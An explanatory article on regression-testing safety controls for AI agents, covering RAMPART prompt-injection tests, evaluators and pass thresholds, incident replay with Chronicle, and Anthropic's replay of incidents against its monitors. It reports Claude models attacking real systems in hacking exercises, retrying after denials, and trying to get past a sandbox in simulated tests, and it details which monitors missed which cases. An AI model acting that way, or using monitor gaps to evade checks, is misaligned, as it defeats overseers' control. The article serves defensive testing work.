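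Next, the team writes the scenario as a pytest test. In an attack test, RAMPART plants hostile text in something the agent will read, such as a document or an email, and then gives the agent an ordinary task. This is the only attack type included in the framework, according to Microsoft's *Overview*, though Microsoft plans to add more. A probe, the second kind of test, plants no hostile text and checks that the agent does what it should, such as completing a $450 refund.

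The test also needs an evaluator, which looks for one condition. Microsoft's *API Reference — Evaluators* lists four: a tool call with particular arguments, a phrase in the answer, a side effect such as a web request, and anything a language model judge can recognise. RAMPART marks a run unsafe if the evaluator finds its condition during an attack, but safe if it finds the condition during a probe.

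When a gateway is under test, the result can depend on whether the evaluator checks for requested actions or completed ones. For example, planted text might get the agent to request an $800 refund, which the gateway denies. If the adapter reports every call the model requests, an evaluator that checks for the refund call will cause RAMPART to mark the run unsafe, even though no money has moved. With an evaluator that checks for a completed refund, RAMPART will mark the same run safe.

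A safe run doesn't show why the refund didn't happen. Microsoft's sample output labels safe runs "Agent defended successfully", which could mean either that the model ignored the planted text or that a gateway denied the call.

Developers can combine evaluators with "and" and "not", so a test could look for a refund that the agent requested but that never went through. Microsoft's guide doesn't include such an example. According to the guide, an empty list of side effects means "no observations," not "nothing happened," so if the adapter can't detect refunds, every attempted refund would look blocked.

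The team can have RAMPART repeat the test and can choose what share of the trials must be safe. The tests run in the build pipeline, which automatically checks each change to the code. When developers give the agent a new tool, they can add its safety test in the same change.

### What a pass threshold allows

Microsoft's announcement gives "this action must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs" as an example threshold. Taken literally, this threshold would be met by an agent that paid out two forbidden refunds in ten trials.

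The software is stricter than that. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* also explains an 80% threshold as a minimum pass rate, but adds that a single unsafe trial fails the whole group. The source code, printed in Microsoft's *API Reference — pytest Plugin*, confirms this. A group passes only if no trial is unsafe and the share of safe trials reaches the threshold. With ten trials and a threshold of 80%, the rule works like this:

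| Safe trials | Unsafe trials | Trials with an error or no result | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | Passes |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | Fails |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | Fails |

The 80% threshold therefore allows for trials that crashed or gave no clear verdict, but not for trials in which the agent did harm. In a group of three trials, which Microsoft uses in some of its examples, all three must be safe to meet the threshold, because two out of three is only 67%.

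In Microsoft's sample RAMPART output, the line for a group with one safe and one unsafe trial begins with "PASS" and ends with "FAILED", so it needs careful reading. According to Microsoft's *CI Integration*, each trial counts as a separate pytest test, and RAMPART doesn't change pytest's exit codes. A pipeline that checks only the exit code would therefore probably stop after one error, even if the group had met its threshold.

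The opposite mistake, reporting success for a group that failed, is worse because a change could go live without any test of the control having run. This can happen if pytest skips every trial, perhaps because a password is missing. The group fails in that case, but pytest normally reports success for skipped tests.

A pass threshold below 100% is hard to justify for a control that applies a fixed rule. If two out of ten $800 refunds get past the $500 limit, calling the gateway 80% effective is misleading, because a specific fault must be letting them through. The gateway may fail open when it is busy, or some refunds may bypass it. The allowance for errors needs the same caution, because a control that fails open does so when something else has gone wrong.

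Microsoft (2026) offers a control of this deterministic kind, FIDES, as an experimental part of its software for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. It enforces its policy before a sensitive tool runs. Given the same labels and call, it should reach the same decision in every trial.

A lower threshold makes more sense for testing the model itself, or a guardrail that uses a language model, because their answers vary. But an 80% threshold still allows an action to succeed in 20% of attempts, which gives it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A fixed threshold can also hide a decline unless each result is compared with the earlier one. For example, a guardrail that stopped 99% of attacks last month and 82% this month would pass both times.

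### What the model says and what the system does

A team can run hundreds of tests after every change without testing any control. PyRIT, for example, fits easily into a build pipeline, but the Cloud Security Alliance found that it scores a model's output and doesn't itself check whether the system enforces a control.

In the Alliance's tests of access rights, a script sends the model a message saying that it has received higher privileges, requests something restricted, and scores whether the model refuses. The privileges exist only in the conversation. The Alliance calls them "simulated constructs rather than enforced system controls", so a refusal doesn't show whether the real system would have rejected the request.

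If someone switched the refund gateway to log-only mode, the scores from such a suite might not change, because they depend on the wording of the replies. The Alliance says testers need to connect PyRIT to the records of the agent's own software to find out whether the agent carries out forbidden tool calls. In RAMPART, an adapter can provide this connection if the team writes it to report what the tools did.

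Text scores are also a poor substitute for tests of the agent's actions. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that, for three of the models it tested, the safety of their answers gave little indication of the safety of their tool calls. A model update could therefore improve every score in a text-based suite while the agent kept requesting forbidden refunds.

### Turning an incident into a test

Incidents are a good source of tests because they are failures that have already happened. Microsoft designed RAMPART partly so that developers could encode an incident or a red team's finding as a test once and rerun it after every change.

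A fix may stop the reported attack but miss a slightly different one. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, described how the company's incident responders tested for this in Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. They used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of one reported vulnerability and tested their mitigations on all of them. Kumar said this reduced weeks of expert work to hours. The article gives no figure for how many variants the mitigations stopped.

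A live model also may not repeat the harmful call when an incident is replayed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) avoids this problem by recording the original run and replaying only part of it. In one of its six examples, an agent issued a refund after taking the amount from the order's identification number, and the fix was to cap refunds.

The replay uses the model's recorded request but runs the refund tool's current code. The test then checks that the cap stopped the refund. The forbidden call always reaches the control, even if the current model would not make it.

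Chawla and Koul compared their method with a test that replayed every step from the recording, including the tool's result. That test never ran the tool, so it returned the same bad refund whether or not the cap existed. In all six examples, it failed both the faulty and the corrected code, while their method failed only the faulty code.

They then made 192 small changes to the protected tools to see which the tests would detect. The tests caught 51, and none of the changes they missed let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 of the missed changes were impossible to catch with these recordings, because each contains only one input. For example, a recorded $800 refund is blocked whether the limit is $500 or $700, so replaying it can't show that someone has raised the limit from one to the other.

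The evidence is preliminary because Chawla and Koul wrote the examples, the protections and the checks together, and simulated the models. All six tests ran in 3.6 milliseconds without calling a model, so a team could run them after every change. The replay runs the real tool, so they advise pointing a destructive one at a sandbox. If the refund limit is in a gateway instead of the tool, the live part of the replay has to include the gateway.

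### Anthropic's replay of its incidents

Anthropic has tested monitors on a larger scale, using its transcripts of the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises, to find out which of its monitors would have caught the behaviour. It reported the following results. For the last three kinds of monitor, they cover the three incidents it disclosed in July.

| Monitor | When it acts | Result |
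|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Before a tool call runs | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Auto-mode classifier from Claude Code | Before a tool call runs | Would have blocked two of three incidents |
| Cyber classifiers from public Claude models | During the session, which they can end | Would have blocked all three |
| New offline monitors | After the actions | Would have missed one of three |

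Of the controls meant to work in these exercises, the live monitors performed best, but Anthropic built them after the incidents. Their success confirms that the repair covers the known cases, and is weaker evidence that it would cover an incident Anthropic hasn't seen.

The cyber classifiers had a perfect result, but they reacted to the instructions alone, because those described an attack exercise. They would have ended a permitted exercise too, so Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking evaluations. A replay of incidents can't expose this fault unless it also includes legitimate exercises.

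"Blocked" also needs some interpretation. The auto-mode classifier would have denied 66% and 55% of the model's actions in the two incidents it would have stopped, and 7% in the third. A recorded transcript continues unchanged after each denial, whereas a real agent would react to it.

Anthropic restarted some runs from the point of a denial, in experiments it describes as limited. Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target, while Claude Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was denied again. *RAIL Guard* reports a more reassuring result. In 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after a safety warning, it never switched to a different unsafe call.

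The offline monitors can't block anything, but they are supposed to find what the other layers miss. Without the replay, Anthropic might have learned of the gap only from another incident. Anthropic says it will make these monitors more robust, and in the meantime it runs an additional one for this kind of incident.

### Overfitting, refusals and new attacks

If a team keeps adjusting its guardrail until it passes the regression suite, the guardrail may work well mainly on that suite. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests how large this effect can be. It tested guardrail models, which classify prompts as safe or harmful, on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's score fell by only 6.5 percentage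 points.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the new prompts were also subtler than the published ones. The study concerns text rather than tool calls, and a rule that compares a refund with $500 is much less prone to overfitting. Even so, the guardrail that looked best on the published prompts did badly on the new ones, and an operator who reran only the published set would have had no warning.

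Improvements in the model can also weaken a suite. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get past its sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did. If an operator used that scenario to check whether a monitor blocks escape attempts, switching to the newer model would leave almost no attempts to block, and the suite would still pass with the monitor turned off.

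Rerunning AMTSO's baseline after each model update would show whether the new model still makes the forbidden call. If it doesn't, the operator could look for a scenario in which it does. The operator could also replay the call from a recording, as Chawla and Koul do. This tests the control on the old call but doesn't show which calls the new model would make.

The evaluator can also be inconsistent. Microsoft warns that RAMPART's language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and recommends fixed settings for repeatable results. Chawla and Koul point to research showing that models can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A test may therefore fail because the judge's verdict changed, even though the control did not. Checking for a tool call or a completed refund requires less interpretation than judging a transcript.

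An average score can hide a regression, since a new rule might fix five old cases and break a sixth. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a check that replays every past case after a change. The change fails if any case gets worse by more than a set amount on any measure, regardless of improvements elsewhere. Replaying every case can also help find conflicts between rules that each passed their own test. According to the paper, the check finds only regressions that its cases exercise.

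Anthropic's experience supports that warning. Its pre-release tests now cover the incidents, but it says the earlier tests "did not anticipate them". It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It is now adding runs that last thousands of turns, tasks that can't be completed, and settings with several agents. It expects that other gaps remain.

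*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends building a regression suite from past incidents, red team attacks and invented corner cases, so that it covers more than what has already gone wrong. It treats replaying the suite without failures as the first of three gates. The second is a set of harder tests in a simulation. In the third, the new version runs in the background or on a small share of real traffic, and the team can quickly withdraw it.

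*Persona Guardrail* (2026) applies a similar sequence to the guardrail's own policy. Each new version must meet set thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. The team then runs it in shadow mode, logging its verdicts without enforcing them, and compares them with the active policy's verdicts. Next, the team enforces the new version on a limited basis. If the team finds a regression, it stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous version.

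The operator still has to test the block once enforcement is on, and again after restoring an old policy. Restoring a policy brings back the rules but not the model or tools they were written for, so a refund tool that has since switched from cents to dollars would still pay out the $800.
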